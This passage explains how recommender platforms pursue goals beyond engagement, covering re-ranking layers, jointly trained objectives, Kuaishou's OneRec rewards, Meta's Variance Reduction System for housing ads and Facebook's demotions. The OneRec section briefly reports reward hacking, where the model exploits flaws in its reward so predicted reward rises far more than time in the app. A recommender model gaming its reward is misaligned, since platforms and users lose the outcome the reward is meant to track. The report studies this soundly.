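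LTP-MMF applies this idea to a model based on embeddings and combines it with a fairness term like P-MMF's, which favours the worst-off provider. Both terms are necessary. The uncertainty bonus goes to any little-known item, including a large label's new release, and it disappears once the service has learned enough about the item, even if the small label still has little exposure.

LTP-MMF updates the model after each batch of responses, because updating it after every response would be too slow. Batch size affects the balance between accuracy and fairness. Xu and colleagues prove that the method's average shortfall per visit, measured against an ideal planner, shrinks as visits accumulate. In tests on three datasets, the method did better over the long term than the alternatives.

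### Whether a joint objective escapes the loop

A fixed weight in the loss can lose its effect as the model is retrained, just as a fixed bonus can, even though each retraining on the joint objective applies the goal to the new scores. In the earlier example, a weight of 1 put B1's score halfway between its play rate and the large label's average score, which was enough for fourth place.

Suppose the new log puts B1's play rate at 0.37 and A4's at 0.48, which raises the large label's average to 0.5325. The same weight now gives B1 a score of

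$$\frac{0.37+0.5325}{2}=0.451$$

This is below A4, so the independent label gets no exposure. The weight would have to be above 2.1 to put B1 back on the list. A joint objective with a limit and a multiplier is the counterpart of a quota or a controller because it can raise the weight automatically during training, but it acts only when the platform retrains.

A model trained on a joint objective also learns from the same log. If the log understates interest in B1, the prediction term lowers the score while the goal's term raises it. The weak providers in the LTP-MMF simulation lost exposure even though the recommender balanced both goals perfectly according to its own estimates. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the wider field, similarly concludes that enforcing a fairness rule at one point often doesn't ensure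 fairness later and can even make inequality worse.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards it accumulates over many steps, could in principle account for these later effects. De Pasquale and colleagues describe recommenders trained this way as promising but still largely experimental. These recommenders are also hard to evaluate before launch, because the available data come from the platform's previous system.

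Joint training does avoid one common cause of erosion. A new model may produce scores on a different scale, which can leave a separate bonus too small or too large. In joint training, the goal's term acts on the new scores during training. But erosion is harder to detect in a jointly trained model. An engineer can compare rankings with and without a re-ranking layer at any time, whereas a joint objective produces no unadjusted ranking unless the platform also trains a second model without the goal.

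### Checks after each retraining

Before launching a new model, a platform can run it on recent requests with the layer attached and compare the results with the old model's. The comparison should include the group's exposure in the final list and the relevance lost to the layer. If the layer uses a controller, the size of the bonus is also worth comparing.

| Group's exposure | Relevance lost to the layer | Likely explanation |
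|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The bonus is too small for the new scores |
| Steady | Rises | The new model ranks the group lower |
| Steady | Falls | The new model ranks the group higher by itself |
| Falls | Rises | Retrieval supplies fewer or weaker candidates from the group |

In the worked example, a fixed bonus produces the first pattern and a reserved slot produces the second. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer found the third when their layer had fewer artists to move. The platform should set alarms on both cost and exposure, because tracking only cost would miss the failed bonus and tracking only exposure would miss the reserved slot's doubled cost. Since training runs vary at random, it should also train the same model more than once to see how much these figures normally move.

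The second pattern needs a closer look before anyone weakens the layer. If listeners play B1 37% of the time and A4 48%, the reserved slot causes a loss of 0.047. If the true rates are still 0.40 and 0.45, the loss is 0.022, and the extra 0.025 is an error in the model's estimates. Corrected data from a lottery can show which case is true.

A holdout measures how much the re-ranking layer reduces engagement, without relying on the model's scores. The platform shows a small random group of users the base model's ranking without the layer and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. This needs a lot of traffic. If 40% of visits lead to a play and the layer lowers that to 39.4%, a relative drop of 1.5%, the holdout needs about 52,000 visits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

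Even a large holdout doesn't show what would have happened if the layer had never existed, because the model that serves the holdout has also learned from how other users responded to the re-ranked lists. If the layer helped the model learn that people like B1, the holdout group will get B1 too, and the comparison won't capture that benefit. To measure it, the platform would have to train a separate model on the holdout's data alone, which may not be enough to train it well.

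Facebook's failed demotions show that a layer can lose its effect. These checks assume that the base model and the layer are separate, which may no longer be true once a platform replaces its whole pipeline with a single model.

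## Moving goals into a single model that replaces the pipeline

Some platforms are replacing retrieval, scoring and re-ranking with a single generative recommender. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual models score every candidate and sort them, whereas generative ones produce the recommended item directly, much as a chatbot produces its next word. The best-documented example is OneRec, from the video platform Kuaishou. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that an early version increased watch time by 1.6%. If a platform ran only this model, it would have no later step for applying a quota or a bonus, so every stakeholder goal would have to enter through training.

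### Generating an item's code

A chatbot picks each word from a fixed vocabulary, but Kuaishou has billions of videos, too many for each to have its own entry. OneRec instead gives each video a semantic ID made of three codes that run from coarse to fine. The system first computes an embedding from the video's images, text and speech, using a model trained to give similar embeddings to videos with similar audiences. It sorts all the embeddings into clusters, and the number of the video's cluster is its first code. It then subtracts from each embedding the centre of its cluster, clusters the remainders to get the second code, and repeats the step for the third.

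The model generates the codes $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ in order, so the probability of recommending video $i$ to user $u$ is

$$\pi(i\mid u)=P(c_1\mid u)\,P(c_2\mid u,c_1)\,P(c_3\mid u,c_1,c_2)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, the video's probability is 0.001. At each step the model keeps only the most promising partial IDs, and it ends with 512 candidates.

A new video gets its codes from its content, so the model can recommend it before anyone has watched it. However, the model assigns the same probability to items that share an ID. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) examines this problem in recommending creators whom a user doesn't yet follow. The model can't tell apart creators with the same ID, which limits how many of the right ones it can find. The paper proposes giving every candidate creator a separate token.

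### Hundreds of goals at different stages

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) justifies replacing Kuaishou's pipeline partly by cost, putting OneRec's operating expenses at 10.6% of the old pipeline's. It also argues that the pipeline had become inconsistent and hard to change because hundreds of goals for users, creators and the wider video community acted at different stages. A rule at one stage could cause an unexpected problem at another, which then needed its own patch.

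This is plausible, since X's late filters can similarly remove a post that an earlier rule has boosted. But the engineers didn't measure how often such conflicts occurred, and a single model can only remove conflicts between stages. New and established creators would still compete for the same slot.

### Three kinds of reward

The model first learns from the interaction log to predict the codes of videos that users saw. One version needed about 100 billion examples. Because the old pipeline chose those videos, the model learns to imitate it and probably picks up some effects of the pipeline's rules. Imitation also keeps the model from doing much better than the pipeline, so Kuaishou adds reinforcement learning.

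For 1% of users, the current model generates 512 videos each, and a reward system scores them. Training then compares each video's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

This figure is called the advantage. If it is positive, training raises the video's probability, and if it is negative, training lowers it.

The main reward is a score for user preference. A neural network computes it from signals such as long views, likes and comments, and can weigh them differently for each user. This score replaces a hand-weighted sum like X's, although engineers still set how much each signal counts in training.

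A format reward trains the model to generate valid IDs, meaning ones that belong to a video. With 8,192 codes at each level, there are about 550 billion possible IDs, and most are invalid. After reinforcement learning without this reward, the model generated invalid IDs more than half the time. Rewarding valid IDs in a random sample of the output raised the valid share to 95% and watch time by 0.30%. Rewarding valid IDs only among the five most likely outputs soon made those five valid, but the valid share of the whole output rose and then fell. A reward for small creators could likewise improve only the part of the list to which the platform applies it.

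The remaining rewards are for the platform's other goals, which at Kuaishou include earning revenue and showing new and rarely watched videos.

### The viral content farms

Content farms on Kuaishou clip and repackage existing videos, with uneven quality. The engineers found that OneRec showed significantly more of these videos without suitable filters after generation. They set a target share for farm videos and, whenever the actual share exceeded it, multiplied each farm video's preference reward by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Exposure of farm videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time spent in the app stayed stable.

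The effect of a given factor depends on the other videos in the group. Suppose the model generates four videos for a user: a farm clip with a reward of 0.80 and three others with rewards of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50.

| Factor α | Farm clip's reward | Farm clip's advantage | Advantage of the best other video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | +1.63 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | +1.30 | +0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −1.41 | +1.41 |

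With a factor of 0.8, training still makes the farm clip more likely, but less strongly. Training makes the clip less likely only if the factor is below 0.67. If all of a user's generated videos came from content farms, the factor would have no effect, because it would shrink the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation by the same proportion.

The experiment shows that a reward can advance a platform goal in a live system without an obvious loss of viewing. It doesn't show whether the reward solved the problem, because the engineers don't publish the target, the factor, the farms' original share or the size of the earlier increase. If farms had 20% of exposure, a 9.59% cut would leave them with 18.1%, which could still be well above their share under the old pipeline. The engineers also don't say which creators gained the exposure.

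They also don't compare the reward with a well-tuned filter or with the same factor applied after generation, so we can't conclude from this case that it was better to intervene during training. They describe such precise control as "fundamentally unavailable in traditional recommendation systems." But FairCo, the re-ranking controller that Morik and colleagues tested, kept film studios' exposure close to a target, at least in simulation.

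The predicted reward can also rise more than the outcome it is meant to improve. In another OneRec experiment, one training setting raised the predicted reward by 5.61% more than the alternative did, but time in the app by only 0.04% more. The engineers attribute this gap to slight reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward. A model could similarly learn to favour content-farm videos that the platform's classifier misses.

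### When a reward works like a bonus

In the ideal case, adding a goal to the reward has the same effect as adding a bonus to the finished model's scores. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, use its known exact solution:

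$$\pi^*(i\mid u)\;\propto\;\pi_0(i\mid u)\,\exp(r_i/\beta)$$

Suppose the platform adds $\mu$ to the reward of every video by a small creator. Taking logarithms shows that each of these videos gains $\mu/\beta$ in log-probability relative to videos by other creators. A re-ranking layer could add the same constant to these videos' log-probabilities under a model trained without the goal. With $\mu=0.07$ and $\beta=0.1$, the constant is 0.7, which roughly doubles the odds of a small creator's video against any video by another creator who isn't small.

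Kuaishou's factor corresponds to a less uniform correction. Multiplying a reward by $\alpha$ subtracts $(1-\alpha)r_i/\beta$, which takes more from farm clips that users like than from those they don't.

OneRec's training only resembles this ideal, because it drops the explicit penalty, standardises rewards within each group and learns from samples. The reward can change which 512 videos the model generates, whereas a later layer can only reorder them.

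### The selection step that survived

Kuaishou tested two versions of OneRec for a week. In one, users saw the model's own top results. In the other, the reward model scored the generated candidates again and selected the best. These are the changes in the main app compared with the existing system:

| Measure | Model alone | With selection by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
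| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% |

Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1% in app time as significant, so the model alone roughly matched the old system on that measure. It did worse on follows, which matter to creators as well as users.

The baseline was also weaker than it looks, because at busy times Kuaishou shows stored recommendations left over from earlier requests, and OneRec replaced only those. The version with selection gained 0.54% over this existing system but only 0.20% over a pipeline that always computed fresh results. The fresh pipeline was therefore about 0.34% better than the existing system, and the model alone would probably have trailed the fresh pipeline by about 0.33%.

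Chen and colleagues observe that in the better version the generative model has become a retrieval stage again. An engineer who wants to reduce farm videos could therefore apply the factor in the selection step instead of in training, since re-ranking is easy to adjust. Kuaishou had everything it needed to compare the two approaches, but the OneRec report includes no such comparison.

### Better top results from a poorer candidate list

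If selection survives, the quality of the whole candidate list matters. Chen and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning changes that list on five sets of Amazon review data. They trained a language model to generate each user's next item and ranked the full catalogue before and after reinforcement learning. These are the results for office products:

| Measure | Before | After | After, with the remedy |
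|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG for the top 10 | 0.1159 | 0.1255 | 0.1264 |
| Next item in the top 50 | 25.7% | 24.2% | 26.3% |
| Next item in the top 500 | 52.8% | 47.7% | 52.1% |

The top-500 figure fell on all five datasets, though by less than a point on three of them. The first ten results improved on most datasets, so a researcher who checked only those would have missed the drop.

The cause is that the log records only one next item per user. Training rewards that item and penalises the other generated candidates, even though similar users go on to choose many of them. When the researchers kept only the penalties, the top-500 figure fell by 19 to 21 points on the two datasets they tested. Keeping only the rewards for correct items prevented the drop but also removed the gain at the top. To fix this, they left the reinforcement learning unchanged and added a second loss term, which penalises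 changes in the relative scores of 16 items per user from outside the generated group.

This could help or hurt small providers. A later layer might have fewer good items to promote, because plausible items in the middle of the ranking drop. But items that the model rarely proposes aren't penalized and tend to rise. On the office data, users whose next item never appeared among the training candidates were 9.6 points more likely to have it in their top 500 afterwards. Chen and colleagues didn't measure exposure by provider, and their largest catalogue had 18,357 items. OneRec's loss may also be smaller, since its preference model can give high rewards to several videos for the same user.

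### New videos under OneRec-V2

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's successor model. The engineers considered reward models prone to reward hacking and compute-intensive, so the version in the main live test learned directly from users' behaviour. It scored each video by comparing the time a user spent on it with the time they spent on past videos of similar length. The top quarter of videos in each batch by this measure counted as +1, videos users marked as disliked counted as −1, and the rest counted as zero.

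The choice of reward affects behaviour. In a test on the main app, training with a reward model increased comments by 15.5% over the first OneRec, while training on viewing time and dislikes increased them by only 0.9%. This simpler reward also has no term for creators and covers only videos that users have seen.

OneRec-V2 handled only part of users' requests in the main test, but Kuaishou also sent it every request from a separate 1% of users. Among these users, likes rose by 15.0% and comments by 29.2% in the main app, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% there and by 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. Cluster density, apparently a measure of how similar the recommended videos are, rose by 11.7% in the main app and 7.9% in Lite. The engineers call this a critical challenge.

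The baseline was the first OneRec, which served only about a quarter of traffic, so the comparison group probably still got most of its videos from the old pipeline. If so, the drop may partly reflect the loss of the pipeline's special support for new videos, which the new reward did not include. A reward for new videos might restore their exposure, but the engineers left the problem for future work. The company had earlier reported better delivery of new videos with the first OneRec, in a test where the old pipeline still handled most requests.

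### Where these systems stood in late 2026

Most generative recommenders still supply candidates to another model. Chen and colleagues list ten systems at large platforms that use reinforcement learning or a similar method. Six, at Taobao, Tmall, JD and Pinterest, pass their output to a separate ranker. The other four, all from Kuaishou, can also serve as retrieval for a reward model.

Yandex Music has gone further towards a single model. In a live test reported in *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026), one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a preliminary ranker and a final ranker. The number of active users rose by 1.41% and listening time by 1.62%. The model still contains a separate ranking module, which scores up to 1,200 generated tracks for several outcomes and adds up the scores with fixed weights. An engineer could presumably add a bonus for small labels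 there, as in the old pipeline. Lipkina and colleagues didn't measure artist diversity, the coverage of rarely played music or the concentration of exposure, so the test doesn't show whether small artists gained or lost.

A generative model doesn't have to narrow what users see. In Kuaishou's push notifications, the model from *PushDualGen* (2026) gave more exposure than the existing service to content categories with less than 1% of total exposure. That is encouraging for niche subjects, but a few large creators could still dominate each category.

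Kuaishou continues to develop both approaches. *OneBar* (2026) presents a generative model that suggests search queries below videos in the main feed and learns from behaviour without a separate reward model. The company is also extending a new generative re-ranking system, GoalRank, in its short-video recommendations, according to Yicai's report on its third-quarter results, *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed the system in *GoalRank* (2025) as an alternative to the usual method, in which one model proposes whole lists and another picks the best. Yicai reports that GoalRank has increased viewing time without using more computing power to serve recommendations. It's unclear whether GoalRank re-ranks videos from OneRec, the old pipeline or both.

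## Deciding who owns the goal and how it is audited

Kuaishou built OneRec partly to get rid of rules that patched other rules. Most platforms keep adding such rules, often because the people responsible for a stakeholder goal don't control the model's training. Who owns the goal therefore affects where it enters the system and how much an outsider can check.

### Why teams choose a layer

In *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020) repeat LinkedIn's reason for re-ranking in Talent Search, which is that a re-ranking layer works with any model. They add that the layer requires no change to the training pipeline, whereas many penalties added to the training objective scale poorly to very large datasets.

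Their layer adjusts LinkedIn's suggestions of people to connect with. Infrequent members appear less often in the training data, so the model may score them too low. The layer replaces each candidate's score with its percentile among candidates from the same group who received invitations, after correcting for their positions in the list. If 0.30 is higher than 80% of the scores of invited infrequent members, and 0.50 is higher than 80% of the scores of invited frequent members, both scores become 0.80. The layer can then map the results back to the original range, because other systems may also use the scores.

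A setting $\alpha$ blends the new score with the old one:

$$\alpha\times\text{new score}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{old score}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero switches the layer off immediately. Engineers have both scores for every candidate, so they can see what the layer changed. Learning the percentiles from five million simulated examples took nine seconds on a laptop. A platform could update them between retrainings.

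In a live test with $\alpha=0.99$, invitations to infrequent members rose by 5.72% and accepted invitations by 4.85%, with no significant change for frequent members. This is good evidence that a lightweight re-ranking layer can work at LinkedIn's scale. The test didn't include a jointly trained model, so it doesn't show that joint training would have done worse.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. They found that many teams looked first to their training data, which suggests that layers aren't always the first choice. But a team must control the data to act on them, and a small fairness team may control neither the data nor the model.

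### Corrections on top of corrections

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe the problems such convenience can cause later. They use the term "correction cascade" for a series of models that each adjust the output of the one before. Each correction depends on the errors of the previous model, so improving that model can make the whole system worse.

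Suppose listeners would play B1, the independent label's better song, 48% of the time, but the base model scores it at 0.40. One team adds a layer that multiplies the label's scores by 1.2. Another team later trains a more accurate model, which scores B1 at 0.48.

| Base model's score for B1 | Layer | Final score | B1's slot | Position-weighted relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | × 1.2 | 0.48 | 4 | 1.404 |
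| 0.48 | × 1.2 | 0.576 | 2 | 1.393 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.40 | none | 1.391 |
| 0.48 | None | 0.48 | 4 | 1.404 |

Relevance falls if the better model is deployed while the re-ranking layer is still on, or if the layer is removed while the old model is still in place. If the teams test these two changes separately, each will reject its own, even though the changes work well together. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock.

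They also warn about systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. If the team that sends notifications uses the layer's scores, switching off the layer will also change the notifications, so quick reversal is less safe than it looks.

One proposed remedy is to give the original model inputs that let it learn the correction itself. This suits a layer that compensates for prediction errors, but not a quota that reflects a policy choice and would be needed even with perfect scores. Training the goal into the model also moves the dependencies inside the model, where changing one input can alter the influence of all the others.

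### How an engagement team can undo a layer

A new model can make a fixed bonus ineffective, as in the earlier example of a 0.06 bonus for the independent label. Suppose one team owns that bonus, and another team, which tries to increase plays, tests such a model. B1 drops off the list and A4, the song it had displaced, returns. If the original scores were right, position-weighted relevance rises by 1.6%, even though the new model predicts no better than the old one.

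The team will probably credit its model with the increase and launch it. If the team tests twenty models that are equally good at predicting plays, one that happens to disable the bonus starts with a 1.6% advantage. Repeated testing therefore favours changes that weaken the layer, although nobody has chosen to do so.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* and found that unclear accountability and misaligned incentives often obstructed their work. The remedy for the music service is to retune the bonus for each new model until the label gets the same exposure as before, and only then compare plays. Someone also needs the authority to block a launch that fails the exposure test, because otherwise the layer's owner can only report the problem.

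### What Meta's Variance Reduction System adjusts

A legal settlement can give an outside party some of that authority. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleging that its delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled when the suit was filed. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which is meant to make the mix of people who see a housing ad resemble the mix eligible to see it.

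Retraining one model probably would not have fixed the imbalance, because Meta's ad delivery is a system of "hundreds of interacting models" (*Toward fairness in personalized ads*, 2023). Competition from other advertisers and random variation can also skew an ad's audience, so VRS acts on the imbalance whatever its cause. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) classes VRS as post-processing.

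Whenever Meta has space for an ad, eligible ads compete in an auction. VRS multiplies one part of a housing ad's total:

$$\text{total}=\text{value to the advertiser}\times m+\text{quality}$$

The value to the advertiser is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user responds. Suppose a housing ad has a value of 4 and a quality score of 1, and the best rival's total is 6. Without VRS, the housing ad loses 5 to 6. With $m=1.5$ applied to the value, its total is 7 and it wins. In the version that Timmaraju and colleagues describe, the upward multiplier is just large enough to have put a housing ad first in about 40% of past auctions. A downward multiplier can push the ad towards the bottom.

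A trained controller decides when to apply them. It receives an embedding of the user's behaviour and a periodic, deliberately noisy measurement of which groups the ad has underserved, but not the user's sex or race. During training, each impression (one display of the ad) raises the reward if it goes to an underserved group and lowers it if it goes to an overserved group. If women are underserved and the next ten impressions go to six women and four men, the reward is 2. Meta acknowledges that the embeddings probably correlate with demographic traits. Without some correlation, the controller couldn't tell which users are likely to belong to an underserved group.

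One controller handles sex and another handles estimated race, and the system boosts the ad only if both agree. Like FairCo, it keeps responding to measured exposure.

### The agreed thresholds and the published results

For each ad, the settlement compares each group's eligible share $e_g$ with its share of impressions $d_g$:

$$\text{variance}=\frac12\sum_g|e_g-d_g|$$

If the eligible audience is half women and half men, and 60% of impressions go to women, the variance is 10%. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court what percentage of housing ads had to have a variance within 10% and what percentage within 5%. These targets rose during the first year. The last column below comes from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the outside reviewer's report on May to August 2024. All figures are for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

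| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded every target, including the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse also verified that Meta complied in the four earlier periods, starting in January 2023.

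Meta's own two-week experiment allows a rough estimate of how many ads would have met the limits without VRS, which these figures don't show. In the experiment, VRS cut the share of ads over the 10% limit by 76% for sex and 54% for race. In mid-2024, 6.3% of ads with at least 300 impressions were over the limit for sex and 16.2% for race. If VRS was still having the same effect, about 27% and 35% would have been over without VRS. By this estimate, most ads would have met the limits anyway, and the improvement came from a substantial minority.

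### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every reported ad from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It also tested the calculations on synthetic data and found that the results were sensitive to how Meta assigns people to racial groups from their surnames and neighbourhoods. It judged Meta's method reasonable. This is strong evidence that Meta calculated the agreed figures correctly, but much weaker evidence that the totals were right, because Guidehouse had no separate record of who saw the ads.

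Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by buying 36 pairs of identical ads for products and services such as hair care, golf and university courses. They labelled one ad in each pair as housing to turn VRS on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% for every ad without VRS and below 10% for every ad with it. They had to estimate the eligible shares from the average audience of the ads with VRS, which probably makes those ads look closer to the target than they were, but the drop is large and consistent.

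The same ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average with VRS, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The compliance figures count only impressions, not cost or the number of different people reached. Showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced if the eligible shares were equal. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it with VRS than without.

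Some of the cost may be avoidable. Splitting a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, White women and White men usually reached more people in every group than VRS did with the same money. But housing advertisers can't target people by sex or race, so Meta would have to split the budget itself, using the individual demographic estimates that it kept out of the controller.

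The targets also count every ad equally, whether it gets 1,000 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated from political ads that if a platform exempted the largest 19% of ads, as the 81% target for race permits, it would exempt 78.9% of impressions. They don't show that Meta did this, but a reviewer could easily rule it out by reporting results separately for large and small ads.

### After the settlement

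According to the U.S. Department of Justice, court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026. Meta's duty to run VRS and the department's promise not to sue it again over the same allegations applied only during that term. Meta doesn't appear to have announced whether it has since kept, changed or withdrawn the system. The Fair Housing Act still applies to its ads, but the numerical targets and four-monthly reports are no longer required.

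The public results are also incomplete. The January 2025 version of the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five reports. They cover the first 20 of the about 41 months that Meta had to run the system.

Meta set its own terms for ads outside housing from the start. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that Meta would extend VRS to employment and credit ads. Imana and colleagues tested the hair-product ad under each label on three audiences. Black users made up 43–44% of the people shown the ad when it was labelled as housing, 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit, and 60–65% without VRS. One ad isn't enough to judge the whole extension, but the results suggest that VRS changed who saw the ad much more under the housing label, where a court could enforce a target.

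### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, and also before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections and children. The assessment must consider the recommender's design. If the platform finds a risk, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce it, which may include testing and adapting the recommender.

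The act lets the platform choose between re-ranking and retraining, and it sets no numerical target for exposure. An auditor therefore can't check compliance by recalculating a percentage, as Guidehouse could, and has to judge whether the measure reduced the risk. Platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to the relevant data. They must also keep the supporting documents for each risk assessment for at least three years, and explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders if regulators ask.

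### Records for an audit

Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that outsiders should be able to measure the goal and that it shouldn't depend on past delivery. VRS's goal does depend on past delivery, because it weights eligible users by how many ads they saw in the previous 30 days. If a target audience has equal numbers of men and women but men saw 60% of those ads, VRS counts a 60% male audience for a housing ad as balanced.

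An auditor also needs to reconstruct what the platform did and what would have happened otherwise. Some of the records this requires are the same for re-ranking and retraining.

| What the auditor has to establish | Re-ranking layer | Joint objective |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Dated definition of the goal and groups, with the person who approved it | The same, linked to each training run |
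| How the system applied it | Every change to the bonus, quota or controller | Loss function, weights, training data and code for each model |
| What it changed | Scores and order before and after the layer, for a random sample of requests | Rankings from a second model trained on the same data without the goal |
| How much is random variation | Probabilities behind any random choices | Results from several training runs |
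| What people received | Final exposure, number of people reached, and cost | The same |

The platform has to save the re-ranking layer's records as it serves the lists, because the base model and the candidates may be gone a month later. For a joint objective, it has to either keep the training data or train the comparison model at the same time as the joint one. Deleting old data to protect users' privacy can make the comparison impossible.

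A holdout without the goal would give the clearest evidence, but a platform under a legal duty may not be free to run one. Meta's simulator is a partial substitute because it can rerun logged auctions with and without the multiplier. In simulation, VRS reduced the share of ads over the 10% limit for sex by 92%, compared with 76% in the live experiment. An auditor who relied only on the simulator would have overestimated the effect, so simulated results need to be checked against at least one live test.

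## Checking a layer in use: demotions at Facebook and YouTube

Unlike Meta's housing ads, Facebook's main feed has had no agreed targets or outside reviewer, so much of what outsiders know about how Meta protects the public there comes from leaked documents and the company's replies to them. One of its main tools is demotion, which lowers the ranking score of a post that a classifier or reviewer has flagged. The post stays on the site, but fewer people should see it.

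### Points for interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz, describes meaningful social interactions (MSI), Facebook's metric behind the change. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points by whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

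Without the multipliers, a post with 100 likes, 10 reactions and five long comments scores 300 points, while a post that starts an argument and gets 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 30 long comments scores 1,120. Facebook used the points to measure how well the feed was doing. To rank posts, it predicted the interactions each one would produce and combined the predictions using weights, much as X does.

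Facebook also had a business reason for the change, since comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. In tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse, and its researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Providers also adapted to the change, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that it had raised the negative share of the party's posts from half to 80%.

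### When a 50% demotion isn't enough

Facebook could cut a flagged post's score in half. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the average post scored a few hundred, so halving a post's score usually pushed it far down the feed. In 2019, however, a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as high as a billion.

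In a hypothetical example, one user's feed has four candidate posts, two of which Facebook has flagged as false. Each post's score is based partly on the interactions Facebook expects soon after showing it and partly on those it expects later, as people reshare it.

| Post | Early interactions | Later reshares | Total | After halving flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election rumour (flagged) | 190 | 1,810 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
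| Miracle cure (flagged) | 170 | 230 | 400 | 200 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 280 | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| Local news report | 210 | 40 | 250 | 250 |

The demotion moves the miracle cure from second place to last. The election rumour loses five times as many points but still comes first, because halving a post's score only moves it below posts with more than half its original score. A post with a billion points would need its score halved 22 times to fall below the holiday photo. One employee wrote of the "scary thought" that civic demotions were "not working."

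Retraining can cause similar erosion, but here the hand-set weights were probably part of the reason. Facebook tended to put high weights on features it wanted people to use, and the weight on live video could reach 600 times the usual value. A cap on scores would have helped. With a cap of 450, the rumour would fall to 225 after the demotion, below both unflagged posts. Moving flagged posts down a fixed number of places would also work, however large the scores became.

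The same reactions could also raise a post's score through the ranking weights and lower it through a demotion. In April 2019 Facebook introduced a demotion for posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but each angry reaction still counted as much as four likes in the ranking. Merrill and Oremus couldn't establish from the documents where Facebook used this demotion or what it achieved.

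### Engagement near the policy line

In a November 2018 note, reproduced in Facebook's *info FB nav misinfo working group call* (2020), Zuckerberg explained why he thought demotions were necessary. He wrote that people engage more with content, on average, as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. According to Zuckerberg, this happened wherever Facebook drew the line, and with revealing photos and offensive posts as well as news. A stricter rule would therefore leave creators with the same incentive to approach the new line. His remedy was to reduce distribution as content approached the line, so that creators would gain nothing by getting close.

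The reduction in views has to more than offset the gain in engagement. Suppose posts just within Facebook's rules get three times the usual engagement per view. If Facebook halves their views, they still get 1.5 times the usual total engagement, so posters still benefit from provoking people. Facebook would have to cut views by more than two-thirds to remove the incentive.

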